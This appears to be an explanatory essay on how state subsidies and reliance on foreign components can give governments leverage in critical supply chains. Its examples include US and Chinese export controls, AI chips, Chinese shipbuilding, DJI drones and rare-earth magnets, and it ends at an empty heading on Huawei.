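# State subsidy, component dependence and strategic leverage in critical technology supply chains

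## The claim, the terms and the main actors

A government can put pressure on another country by withholding something that country's factories need, such as a metal, an engine or a computer chip. It may ban the export outright, delay the paperwork, or just hint that it could do either. Economists study this as geoeconomics, the use of trade and finance for political ends. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) traces the idea that lopsided trade gives one side power over the other to a 1945 book by the economist Albert Hirschman.

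Much of the current debate is about China. Critics of its industrial policy argue that state money made Chinese firms the leading makers of certain parts and materials, which Beijing can now use as bargaining power. But the United States and its allies have the same kind of power. Clayton and colleagues estimate that this group controls 80 to 90 percent or more of the global financial services that many countries use. US rules govern the sale of advanced AI chips around the world, and Japan and the Netherlands have put advanced chipmaking machines on their own control lists. A fair statement of the claim therefore has to apply to all of these states.

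The analysis also has to distinguish the supplier firm from its government. The firm usually wants to keep selling, but the government may want something else, and it acts through an agency that can stop the sale. In the United States this agency is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. In China it is the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM). The firms that buy the parts and the government being threatened may also want different things.

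### Terms

A subsidy is any government support that lowers a firm's costs or raises its revenue, including cheap land and electricity as well as cash. Trade law has a more formal test. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* requires a financial contribution by a government or public body, which can be a grant, loan, equity investment, loan guarantee, tax credit or supply of goods or services. The contribution must also benefit the recipient, as the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* explains, so a state loan on ordinary market terms would not normally count. Support can meet either definition without achieving its aim, and many subsidised firms stay small or go bankrupt.

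A dominant supplier is a firm, or one country's firms together, with such a large share of a product's supply that the rest of the world could not replace it quickly. Component dependence is reliance on a foreign-made part or material inside a product that a firm designs or assembles at home. It is easy to overlook because the label on the finished product gives the country of assembly, not the origin of parts such as the motor or magnet.

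Lock-in occurs when changing supplier takes so much money or time that buyers stay even when they want to leave. Redesign, testing and retraining often cost more than the new part itself. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, Marciniak (2026) reports that European competition authorities have named switching costs and interoperability (how well one firm's products work with another's) as possible sources of lock-in in the AI industry.

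Leverage is the ability to obtain a concession by threatening to withhold something the other side needs. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that blocking it stops every later stage. Clayton and colleagues call an input a chokepoint when one power controls a dominant share of the target economy's supply and alternatives are hard to find. The Wilson Center's *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* uses the term more broadly, to include canals, subsea cables and payment networks, but warns that not every vulnerability is a chokepoint. This warning matters because writers on trade often apply the word to any product with a high import share.

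People often confuse a large market share, dependence and the power to coerce. Suppose one country makes 80 percent of the world's umbrellas. If it stopped exporting them, factories elsewhere could probably make up the shortfall within months, so other countries depend on it very little. Now suppose a rocket maker buys a valve from a small foreign workshop, and certifying another valve would take two years. The rocket maker depends completely on the workshop, even though the workshop has a tiny share of the world's valve sales. The workshop's government may still have no power to coerce anyone. It may lack a law that lets it stop the sale, or it may need the rocket maker to launch the government's satellites.

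Market share starts to matter a great deal when it is close to 100 percent. If a supplier with 85 percent of a market stops selling, the remaining suppliers must grow to nearly seven times their size to replace it. If the supplier had 95 percent, they must grow to twenty times their size. The required growth is smaller if there are stockpiles or if some buyers can do without the product. Clayton and colleagues make the same point about power. They argue that a supplier's leverage falls quickly as its share drops from 95 to 85 percent, because the target goes from having almost no alternatives to having real ones.

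### The claim in six premises

With the terms fixed, the claim can stand as a chain of premises. Each of them can fail by itself.

1. Subsidy made the supplier dominant. It may not have: the firm may owe its position to better engineering, good ore or low wages, or to rivals who left the business because it was dirty and paid badly.
2. Buyers built the supplier's parts into their systems and cannot replace them quickly. This is false wherever a second source exists, or where stocks last long enough for someone to create one.
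3. The supplier's government can make the firm withhold the parts. For that it needs legal authority and some means of enforcement. Goods can leak out through third countries, and the firm may have factories abroad.
4. Withholding hurts the buyer more than the sender. The sender loses revenue at once, and customers who go to the trouble of finding another supplier may never come back.
5. The threat therefore wins concessions. A buyer in real pain can still refuse, if the demand touches something it values more than the part or if it doubts that giving in would bring the supplies back.
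6. So a state that designs controls must count its own dependences. It need not worry much if the target has nothing to withhold in return, or nothing that would hurt.

The premise about subsidy matters less to the rest of the claim than it seems to. If China's magnet makers had grown without state money, their customers would depend on them just as heavily, and Beijing could make the same threat. How the dominance arose matters for other questions, such as whether another state could copy the method and whether trade law offers a remedy. Proof of a large subsidy is therefore not evidence of leverage, though people often infer leverage from subsidy in political argument.

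The premise that threats win concessions is probably the hardest to test. A successful threat does not have to be carried out, so there is no fall in trade to measure. Clayton and colleagues try to get round this by using language models to search company earnings calls and analysts' reports for signs of threats that governments made but did not carry out. Even when a concession follows a threat, the two governments have usually been arguing about several other things at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether the threat caused it.

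A state also has a practical reason to count its own dependences. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a move widely seen as retaliation for broader US controls on chip technology, according to VOA's *China extends suspension of its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

### How an export control works

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before a listed item, technology or service goes to a foreign country or person. It is the legal tool governments usually use to make a private firm withhold something.

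According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations cover, with some exceptions, everything inside the United States and every item of US origin wherever it is. Whether a covered item needs an export licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, which describes items by their technical properties, and an Entity List, which names firms and other bodies. A sale to a name on the Entity List can need a licence even when the same sale to an unlisted firm would not.

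BIS reviews each license application under a policy set in advance for that kind of case. Under a "presumption of denial" the applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case" review leaves the outcome open. For one group of firms on the Entity List, BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* sets case-by-case review for foreign-made goods that can support only telecom equipment below the 5G level, and a presumption of denial for everything else. BIS can change the policy without changing the lists. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some AI chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, though exporters still had to apply. Licensing is more useful for bargaining than a flat ban because officials can speed up, slow down or refuse shipments without writing a new rule.

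Goods made in other countries pose a harder problem, and governments have two ways to reach them.

Under the US *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product can come under US export controls if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value. The limit is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for a few heavily sanctioned countries. BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* defines controlled content, broadly, as US-origin items that would themselves need a licence or a licence exception to go to the product's destination. For example, a German machine might sell for $1 million and contain $300,000 of American parts, of which $200,000 worth would need a licence. Its controlled share is 20 percent, so under this rule it can go to most countries without US permission, but it exceeds the limit for the sanctioned countries. Some products have no minimum. Certain chipmaking machines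 bound for China come under US rules if they contain a single listed American chip, though BIS allows exceptions.

The other way is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. The finished product need not contain any American part. A chip made in Taiwan can fall under the rule because an essential machine in the factory, even a testing machine, is the product of American technology. BIS has written several versions of the rule. Some apply to named firms, some apply to named countries, and the version for advanced AI chips applies to destinations worldwide. BIS kept that worldwide reach when it rewrote its chip rules in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

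China has drafted rules that resemble the American *de minimis* and foreign direct product rules, as Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) points out. Under *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a company outside China would need a Chinese permit to export certain magnets, certain materials for coating chips, and parts that contain them, if listed Chinese rare earths (a group of metals used in strong magnets, among other things) made up 0.1 percent or more of the item's value. For a $10,000 component, that threshold is $10, compared with $2,500 under the usual American limit, which applies to a far longer list of goods. The notice also covers items made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology. The ministry would in principle refuse permits for military users, and would decide case by case on items for making advanced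 chips or for AI research with possible military uses.

These Chinese rules on foreign-made goods are not in force. Beijing paused them in November 2025 after a summit with President Trump, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The pause does not repeal the rules. When China also extended the suspension of its ban on gallium and germanium, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that the general licensing requirements and the prohibition on exports to US military users remained in place.

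Part of the reason a factory in a third country would obey either government must be that it expects to need more American machines or Chinese metal next year. If so, rules with this kind of reach rest on the dependence that the claim describes, and they should weaken as foreign factories find other suppliers.

### AI chips and trained models

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Those tasks take an enormous number of calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, and an accelerator does many of them at the same time. The best-known examples are the data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) of the American company Nvidia.

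US rules measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 8,000, as does one that performs 500 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers. Since October 2023, as the Georgetown University research centre CSET explains, BIS has identified controlled chips by their TPP, their performance density, and whether the maker designed or marketed them for data centres. A controlled chip's destination determines whether it needs a licence.

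Those calculations produce a trained model. During training, a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model gives useful answers. The weights can be stored as files, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers query the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and use to run the model on their own computers.

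A company can also use chips from a distance, by renting computing power in another country and training its own models there, so that no chip crosses the border. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under a rule in force since November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide computing power above a set threshold to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same rule removed model weights from the control list, which had covered those of the most advanced closed models since January 2025. Openly posted weights would normally fall outside the US rules anyway, because the rules generally do not cover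 software that anyone may obtain and pass on without restriction.

These forms of access differ in how far a government can withhold them. It can stop a shipment of chips, but chips already delivered keep working. Access to a model on the developer's servers can end within minutes. Nobody can recall model weights that people have already downloaded, although running them still requires chips.

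## How a subsidy can create a dominant supplier

The first premise of the claim is that state support made the supplier dominant. In the usual account of how this could happen, a government covers part of a firm's costs, so the firm can charge less than its rivals and survive. The low price attracts customers, and as the firm makes more units, it learns to make each one more cheaply. Eventually rivals without support cannot match its price and leave the market. Parts makers set up near the remaining firm because it is a big customer, and having them nearby lowers its costs further. By then the firm would keep its lead even if the government stopped paying.

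A subsidy can fail at any of these steps. The firm may keep the money as profit or use it to stay in business without improving.

### Learning by making

Learning is the step that could turn a temporary payment into a lasting advantage. Economists often describe it with an experience curve. In many industries the cost of a unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time a firm doubles its cumulative output, meaning everything it has ever made. As a formula:

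C(Q) = C(1) × Q^(−b), where b = −log₂(1 − r)

C(Q) is the cost of the Qth unit, C(1) is the cost of the first, and r is the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative output. If r is 20 percent, b is about 0.32. A firm that has made eight times as many units as its rival is three doublings ahead, so its unit cost is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, of the rival's. If the rival spends $100 on a unit, the leader spends $51. The leader can charge $70 and make $19 per unit, while the rival would lose $30 per unit at that price.

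The formula has no term for subsidy, so the leader keeps this advantage even if the subsidy ends. Suppose a government pays a new firm $20 for each unit of a product that costs $100 to make, and the firm sells at $80. Once the firm's cumulative output has doubled, each unit costs $80 to make, and the firm can keep its price at $80 without the subsidy. A rival could reduce its costs along the same curve, but it would have to sell at a loss for much of the way and find someone to fund those losses.

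The curve is a common pattern with many exceptions. Firms with low costs sell more, so part of the link between volume and cost may come from low costs raising volume. The example also assumes that what a firm learns stays inside it, but engineers change jobs and machine makers teach the same methods to several customers. Cumulative output takes longer to double as an industry ages. A firm in its second year can double it within months, while a steelmaker with a century of production may need decades.

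*The market implications of industrial subsidies* (Millot, Rawdanowicz and colleagues, 2025) found that subsidies raised the market shares of the world's largest manufacturers but left their productivity unchanged or lower. The researchers think the firms probably used the money to cover operating costs and cut prices. If the firms had gained market share by learning to produce more efficiently, their productivity should have risen. But many of them make old products such as steel, where they have little left to learn from another year's production, so the finding may not apply to new products. Tax concessions did raise productivity in some estimates, while cheap loans tended to lower it.

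Governments can also help the parts makers directly. Chinese cities tend to start with cheap land and payments to new firms, then move to research support, training and supply-chain coordination as an industry matures, according to *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a research summary from SCCEI, a Stanford University centre. This help may never appear in the accounts of the firm that sells the finished product. It also benefits any competitor that opens in the same city, so it strengthens the country's position more than any single company's.

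Solar panels offer the closest test of whether a supplier's lead can outlast its subsidy. Chinese manufacturers dominate the market after years of heavy state support. They still dominated it in 2023 and 2024, although the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT (2026) notes that manufacturers in OECD countries, most of them rich, received larger subsidies in those years. The test is imperfect because Chinese support continued at a lower level. Shipbuilding shows that a lead can outlast its own subsidy and still be lost to producers subsidised by another state. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, in *Industrial Policy*, describe how Europe, Japan, South Korea and then China each built up its shipyards through a national programme.

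### How large is Chinese support?

Nobody knows exactly how large state subsidies are, and governments generally report them badly. WTO members must notify their subsidies, but the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counted 117 members, or 70 percent, that notified nothing in 2025. According to the French research centre CEPII (2023), China's notifications have included local governments' subsidies only since 2018, although local governments do most of the country's public spending. Company accounts also reveal less about subsidies than they used to. The OECD found that many Chinese firms that once listed their grants individually now report a single sum under "other income".

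Much support also involves no payment to record. Suppose a state bank lends a firm $1 billion at 3 percent. If a commercial lender would have charged 5 percent, the subsidy is $20 million a year, and if it would have charged 4 percent, the subsidy is $10 million. Nobody observes the rate the firm would have paid, so researchers have to estimate it. Cheap steel raises a similar problem, since the government may support the steelmaker while the shipyard that buys the steel gets part of the benefit.

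Three estimates have shaped the debate. *Red Ink* (DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy, 2022), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates China's total spending on industrial policy. *Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), a staff paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), also estimates a national cost. The OECD builds its estimate from MAGIC, a database of support to individual manufacturers.

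| Estimate | Method | Result for China |
|---|---|---|
| DiPippo and colleagues | Add up the targeted support they could measure across the economy, with deliberately low assumptions, and do the same for seven other economies | At least 1.73 percent of GDP in 2019, or $248 billion; more than twice the share in South Korea, which came second |
| Garcia-Macia and colleagues | Estimate cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured sectors, from the accounts of listed firms and the land registry | About 4 percent of GDP a year |
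| OECD | Adds up grants, income-tax concessions and cheap loans to large manufacturers in 15 sectors worldwide, 2005 to 2024 | Three to eight times the support that firms based in OECD countries received, relative to revenue |

The two shares of GDP measure national spending, while the OECD measures subsidies to large manufacturers as a share of their revenue, so the figures are not directly comparable. Xu's *Chinese firms' overseas expansion fuelled by government subsidies* puts the OECD averages at nearly 2.5 percent of revenue for Chinese firms, 0.9 percent for North American firms and under 0.5 percent for European firms.

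The totals depend heavily on the assumptions used. Scott Kennedy, one of the three *Red Ink* researchers, later changed some of them and arrived at a total for China of up to 4.9 percent of GDP, or $700 billion a year, The Wire China reported. That is nearly three times the original figure. China's first place in the ranking looks much more reliable than any of the totals, because it came first even under the low assumptions.

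The OECD also estimated how much subsidies contributed to Chinese firms' gains in market share between 2005 and 2023. Its researchers measured how much share a firm typically gains when its subsidies exceed its sector's average, then used that effect to predict how much Chinese firms would gain from their extra support. The predicted gain was 59 percent of the actual one. For all firms that gained share, wherever they had their headquarters, it was 22 percent. The 59 percent figure is rough because the calculation applies one average effect to very different industries, and Millot and colleagues, whose study supplied that effect, got noticeably different sizes for it from their two statistical methods.

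China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the OECD's finding, complaining that it credited subsidies alone and overlooked Chinese firms' scale, efficiency and technology, according to Li's *China rejects OECD report on industrial subsidies as ‘one-sided’*. The complaint overstates what the OECD found, since the OECD's estimate leaves about two-fifths of the gain to causes other than subsidies.

Zhu and Guo, researchers at the Chinese think tank CF40, give a more detailed reply in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*. They point out that two-thirds of the support the OECD found in China consists of cheap loans, and that without these loans Chinese firms would have received no more than manufacturers elsewhere. They argue that the OECD treated China's benchmark lending rate as the rate for the best borrowers, when almost half of all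 loans in March 2026 had rates below it. The OECD's headline finding therefore depends heavily on a contestable choice of benchmark. The loans may still have been subsidised, because a banking system that lends cheaply to nearly everyone would also make many loans below the benchmark rate.

Zhu and Guo also examined more than 5,300 listed companies and found that subsidies became less important as the most successful firms grew. At the carmaker BYD, subsidies fell from 1.6 percent of revenue in 2018 to 0.3 percent in 2025, while revenue rose about sixfold. Zhu and Guo conclude that subsidies cannot explain recent growth. They may be right, but the experience curve would produce the same pattern in a firm that needed subsidies early and could later do without them. Zhu and Guo accept that some firms relied heavily on subsidies at first. Choosing between the two explanations would require knowing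 what would have happened without that early money.

### What happened in Chinese shipbuilding

*Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) examines China's campaign to become the world's largest shipbuilder. Around 2000, China built less than 10 percent of the world's ships. From 2006 the national plan treated shipbuilding as a strategic industry, and yards received cheap land, steel and loans. By 2009 China had overtaken Japan and South Korea.

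The researchers could not observe the subsidies, so they inferred them from costs. They used data on 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean yards to estimate the cost of building ships and, for the Chinese yards, the cost of opening or expanding. After the policy began, Chinese costs fell by more than steel prices, yard size and similar factors could explain, and the researchers counted the unexplained part as subsidy. They then simulated the world market with and without the subsidies and compared the results.

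By this estimate, China spent 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) on subsidies between 2006 and 2013, close to half of its shipyards' revenue over the same years. The subsidies raised China's share of the world market by 42 percent in relative terms. The model covers only China, Japan and South Korea, and its figures for Japan and South Korea imply that China's share rose from about 29 to 41 percent. About 70 percent of the extra Chinese output replaced ships that Japanese and South Korean yards would have built.

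The campaign was also very wasteful by commercial standards. Each yuan of subsidy added only 0.18 yuan to the industry's lifetime profits. More than two-thirds of the money helped new yards open, and it drew in small, inefficient ones: 143 yards entered, compared with 64 in the simulation without subsidies. The number of active yards then fell by almost half between 2009 and 2020. The timing added to the waste, because 90 percent of the money was spent during the boom of 2006 to 2008, when extra capacity was most expensive. The researchers estimate that support for production and investment would have returned 70 percent during a slump, compared with 38 percent for the same spending in a boom.

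They found no sign that shipyards' costs fell with experience. Costs tended to rise with a yard's past output, probably because the methods for building tankers and bulk carriers were already decades old. China gained its share through lower prices and more capacity, which fits the pattern that Millot and colleagues found across industries.

The method's weakness is that it counts as subsidy anything else that made Chinese yards cheaper after 2006. Barwick and colleagues checked for this by allowing for a general trend over time and by leaving out the newer yards, and the results barely changed. It is harder to judge whether the money was wasted, because the government wanted something other than profit. Production and investment subsidies each raised industry revenue by about 1.5 yuan per yuan spent, and there was tentative evidence that naval shipbuilding benefited too. A state that wants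 bargaining power might accept a poor financial return, but in this case it paid for a crowded industry in which no yard could do much to raise prices.

### DJI, the hard case

Critics of Chinese drone subsidies usually have DJI in mind. Frank Wang founded the company in 2006 in a Hong Kong dormitory and soon moved it to Shenzhen, the centre of China's electronics industry. By 2015 it was the world's largest maker of consumer drones, according to *Who Owns DJI?* (2026), from the drone news site DroneXL.

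DJI leads the drone market by a wide margin, though estimates of its share depend on what people count. CSIS's *Why China's UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine's Negotiating Power* gives DJI 80 percent of the world's consumer market and 90 percent of the US commercial market. Razdan (2026), in *Is the US banning drones from China*, says only that the company accounts for more than half of US commercial drones. DroneXL reports that 96 percent of the in-flight identification signals analysed by the US Federal Aviation Administration came from DJI models. Such signals also come from drones bought years ago, so this figure describes the existing fleet better than current sales.

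#### The state money

There is some evidence that the Chinese state has supported DJI, but it is limited. In February 2022 a Washington Post investigation, also carried by Stars and Stripes (2022), found that four investment bodies owned or run by the Chinese state had put money into DJI in recent years. DJI told the broadcaster KPBS (2022), "The Chinese government has not invested in DJI." Two years later, when DJI sued to get off a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, it acknowledged that two state-owned funds held minority stakes. The funds belonged to a group of shareholders with 5.4 percent of the shares and 0.6 percent of the votes, while Wang and three early investors held 99 percent of the votes. DJI maintains that no government body sits on its board or has any role in its operations.

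DJI's lawsuit has done little to establish how much subsidy the company received. The Pentagon found that DJI had received "an unknown amount of funds" from three state-owned entities, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *SZ DJI Technology Co. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025). The judge had only to decide whether the department had enough evidence for a reasonable mind to accept its conclusion, which is a low bar, and did not have to estimate any subsidy. He rejected the theory that the Communist Party owned DJI but upheld the listing, partly because DJI is a National Enterprise Technology Center, a status that brings tax breaks and cash subsidies. According to DroneDJ (2025), DJI objected that Volkswagen's and Nokia's Chinese businesses also get subsidies and hold state designations but are not on the list. In August 2026 an appeals court sent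 the case back because the judge had not examined the classified evidence that DJI contributes to China's defence industry.

The support that came with DJI's technology-centre status cannot have created its lead, because DJI obtained that status in 2021, six years after it became the market leader. It is quite possible that DJI received earlier help, such as cheap premises from the city of Shenzhen, but outsiders cannot check because the company publishes no audited accounts.

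#### How the American rivals left

DJI's main American rival, 3D Robotics, moved into consumer drones in 2014 and stopped making them in 2016. American Affairs' *Drone Policy in the U.S. and Ukraine* blames state-backed dumping, meaning sales abroad at unfairly low prices. It cites a US Department of Homeland Security report that DJI cut prices by as much as 70 percent in 2016, and argues that an investment from the state-owned China Chengtong Holdings, which it does not date, let DJI ignore market pressure. It also mentions that 3D Robotics' drones had technical problems, and that the United States banned commercial drone flights from 2007 to 2014 while China never did. DJI has long denied dumping, and called the charge a "myth" in a list reprinted in DroneXL's *DJI busts five common myths about the Chinese drone maker* (2020).

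If DJI had received support at the OECD's average rate for large Chinese manufacturers, the subsidy on a $1,000 drone would have been about $25. That would have covered about 4% of a $700 price cut. The rest would have had to come from elsewhere, such as a high profit margin on the old price, falling costs, a clearance of old models, or private investors like the American venture capital firm Accel, which put $75 million into DJI in 2015. DJI may have received far more than the average subsidy, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

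#### Engineering, scale and Shenzhen

The Next Web's *The US has banned the world’s best drones* rejects the subsidy explanation and attributes DJI's low prices to scale, a decade of research and an integrated supply chain in Shenzhen. DJI makes millions of drones a year, while the largest American maker, Skydio, makes thousands. American drones for police and businesses can cost $10,000 to $30,000, compared with $2,000 to $5,000 for similar DJI models.

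Production experience alone could produce a gap of that size. If DJI has made a thousand times as many drones as an American rival, its cumulative output is about ten doublings ahead. If each doubling cuts unit cost by 15 percent, DJI's unit cost would be about a fifth of the rival's, close to the difference in prices. This is only an illustration, since nobody outside the company knows DJI's learning rate and the products differ.

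But scale does not rule out subsidy, because subsidies are meant to create scale. DJI became so large in good part because of its products. The Phantom of 2013 was the first camera drone that a buyer could unpack and fly within an hour, and it opened up a market beyond hobbyists. Being in Shenzhen also helped. When the newspaper Nikkei had a DJI drone taken apart in 2020, it turned out to consist largely of standard components, most of them Chinese, though the radio amplifiers were American. DJI could buy such parts quickly and close to home. Other firms in Shenzhen could do the same, and presumably had access to the same local officials, but none of them matched DJI's success, which points towards engineering and good timing.

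The most useful further evidence would be a dated record of all state support to DJI before 2016, along with its revenue over that period and its unit costs in the year of the price cuts. If DJI sold below cost for a long period and state money covered the losses, the dumping charge would be strong. Researchers would also have to look at drone makers that received support and failed, because studying only the winners would lead them to overrate what subsidy can do. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that failures greatly outnumber successes in Chinese industries such as aircraft and semiconductors. On the present evidence, state support probably helped DJI a little, perhaps mostly through its suppliers, and there is no good reason to think it was decisive.

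MOFCOM can require an export licence from a wholly private company, so Beijing's leverage does not depend on how DJI got its lead. But the origin of the lead affects how long that leverage lasts and what it costs. If a supplier stays cheap only because of subsidies, its government has to keep paying them to maintain its leverage, and rivals can return when the subsidies end. A lead that rests on experience and a dense network of parts makers does not need continued subsidy. If DJI did grow mostly by its own efforts, it may be a cheaper and more durable source of leverage for Beijing than the shipyards that cost 624 billion yuan.

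## What makes a foreign part hard to replace

A supplier's lead gives its government little leverage if customers can switch suppliers within weeks. The second premise of the claim is that customers cannot switch that quickly because they have built the supplier's parts into their own systems. Several obstacles can make switching difficult, and some take much longer to overcome than others.

### Where lock-in comes from

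Sometimes nobody else makes the product. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, as Akimitsu (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of supply-chain chokepoints. A chipmaker that loses access to these machines cannot buy a substitute. More often, another firm makes something similar, and the difficulty is putting it to use.

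A substitute may need months of testing. After the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in the Netherlands, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant in October 2025. The European carmakers' association ACEA said its members already bought similar chips elsewhere, but that approving new suppliers for particular components and raising their output would take several months, while stocks would last only a few weeks. Honda soon halted production at a car plant in Mexico.

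A design can also depend on the properties of one part. Neodymium magnets, most of which come from China, are so strong that a motor that uses them can be small. A ferrite magnet of the same size stores roughly a tenth as much magnetic energy, so a motor that used one would have to be bigger, and the parts around it might have to change too. BMW avoided rare-earth magnets in some electric cars by adopting a type of motor that makes its magnetic field with an electric current. A carmaker can switch motors when it designs a new model, but can hardly do so in the middle of production.

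Software creates a similar problem. Many AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its own chips, and have to adapt and retune that code before it runs well on a rival's. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that staff skills and security procedures also develop around one company's products. This kind of lock-in can be weaker than it looks. During the chip shortage of 2021, Tesla said it had rewritten its cars' software for substitute chips within weeks. Having developed the software in-house probably helped.

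The equipment a buyer already owns also makes a foreign part hard to replace. A mobile operator can easily order a different brand of radio for its next mast, but the new radio has to work with the old ones, and there may be thousands of them. To change brands completely, the operator must send crews to every site while keeping the network running. This is the main difficulty for owners of Huawei networks.

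Finally, a buyer may not know that it depends on a supplier. Car companies buy paint from paint makers, some of which used a sparkling pigment called Xirallic. In 2011 all of it came from one plant in Japan, owned by the German company Merck KGaA. When that year's earthquake closed the plant, Ford told dealers to stop ordering some vehicles in one shade of black and several of red. Bans on finished products can also miss hidden suppliers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, keeps a list of equipment it considers a security risk. It now plans to extend the list to the parts inside products, according to Law360's *FCC Wants To Extend Covered List's Reach To Components*.

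### Measuring dependence

Market share is the easiest measure to find, but it varies by stage of production. China mines 69 percent of the world's rare earths and processes 90 percent, by Akimitsu's figures, so a buyer who looked only at mines would underestimate the dependence. Trade statistics can also understate dependence because they count a German pump as German even if its magnet is Chinese.

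The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) takes account of every supplier's share. Albert Hirschman proposed an early version of it in his 1945 book on trade and power. The modern formula is:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁ is the first supplier's share of the market as a fraction, s₂ the second's, and so on. If four suppliers have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the sum of the squares is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, and the HHI is 3,000. Squaring gives the large suppliers more weight. A market with a single supplier scores 10,000, and US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, in this case about 3.3.

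The HHI depends on whether one counts suppliers by firm or by country. Suppose ten firms in the same country each have 10 percent of the market. The HHI is 1,000 by firm, which looks like healthy competition, but 10,000 by country, and one government could stop the entire supply. Akimitsu finds a similar gap among developers of the most advanced AI models, whose HHI is about 500 by firm and more than 5,000 by country. Competition authorities usually need the figure by firm, but the figure by country matters more for assessing the power of governments.

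Neither version of the index measures how easily buyers could replace what they lose. A country that made nearly all the world's umbrellas would score close to 10,000, even if other countries could easily start making them. Akimitsu argues that a high score does indicate a bottleneck in the AI supply chain, because each market in the study is a single step that users cannot work around. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about engineering that the index cannot confirm.

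The elasticity of substitution addresses replacement directly. It is the percentage fall in purchases from one supplier relative to another, divided by the percentage rise in the first supplier's relative price:

σ = −(% change in quantity ratio) / (% change in price ratio)

If supplier A's price rises 10 percent relative to supplier B's, and purchases from A fall 20 percent relative to purchases from B, the elasticity is 2. If relative purchases fall only 1 percent, the elasticity is 0.1, and buyers can barely switch suppliers.

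Economists mostly estimate this number from ordinary price changes, when buyers can move a few orders between suppliers they have already approved, but losing a supplier overnight is a harsher test. The economists Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar studied the 2011 earthquake and found that the American factories of Japanese companies cut output roughly in line with the fall in their imports, which implies a short-run elasticity close to zero. An elasticity means little without the period it covers, since this one would presumably have been higher over several years, when buyers would have had time to redesign the product.

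Analysts also ask how long it would take to build new capacity. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. A shortage may be shorter than the construction time if other producers have idle machines, or longer if customers must test the new factory's output. Suppose a plant takes 30 months to build, and customers then need 12 months to approve its parts. A buyer with six months of stock would run out three years before the approved parts were available. For most buyers, the length of this gap is probably more informative than the HHI, but calculating it requires details about stocks and testing that companies seldom publish.

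### Why a cheap part can stop a factory

A part's price is a poor guide to its importance. A part's cost share, θ, is what a maker spends on it per unit of the product, divided by the unit's total cost. As Akimitsu explains, a small percentage rise in the part's price raises the product's cost by θ times that percentage.

If a machine costs $10,000 to make and contains one $100 valve, the valve's share of the cost, θ, is 1 percent. Doubling the valve's price raises the cost of the machine to $10,100, or by 1 percent. Even if the valve's price rose tenfold to $1,000, the machine would cost only 9 percent more to make.

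Now suppose the valve is unavailable. The factory normally makes 1,000 machines a month and sells them for $12,000 each. Each machine costs $10,000 to make. Of this, $7,000 is for materials and energy, including the valve, and the factory avoids that expense while it is idle. It still owes the other $3,000, which covers wages and rent. The factory therefore loses $5,000 for each machine it fails to make, or $5 million a month, for lack of valves worth $100,000. Its owner would rather pay up to $5,100 for a valve than close. A foreign government can therefore do far more damage by blocking exports of the valves than by taxing them.

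Not every cheap part is a danger, since most have many makers. Some products can also do without a part for a while. In 2021 General Motors sold some cars without heated seats because it lacked the chips for them. Cheap parts are also cheap to stockpile. A year's supply of valves would cost the factory $1.2 million, less than a quarter of what it would lose in one idle month, though stockpiling works only if the valves don't deteriorate in storage and the design stays the same.

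### Huawei and mobile networks

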